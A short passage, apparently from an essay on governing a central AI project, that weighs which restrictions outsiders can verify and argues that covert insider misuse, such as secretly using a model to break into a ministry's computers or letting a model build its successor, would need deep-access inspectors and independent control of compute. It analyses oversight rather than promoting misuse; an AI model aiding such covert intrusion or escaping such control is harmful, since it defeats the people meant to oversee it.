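Outsiders could easily check part of this restriction. Customers would notice if the project started selling products, and rival companies would complain if it gave one of them better terms. The restriction would also reduce what an overseer could gain by taking control of the project, because the project would have no customers of its own and little money.

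But the project would have the strongest models before anyone else, and training them would probably involve AI systems that do research. The hypothetical plan to let a model build its successor would fall within the project's permitted work. Someone inside could also use a model secretly, for example to break into a ministry's computers, and no customer would notice. Catching that would take inspectors with deep access, and stopping it would take someone who controlled the project's computers and did not answer to its head.
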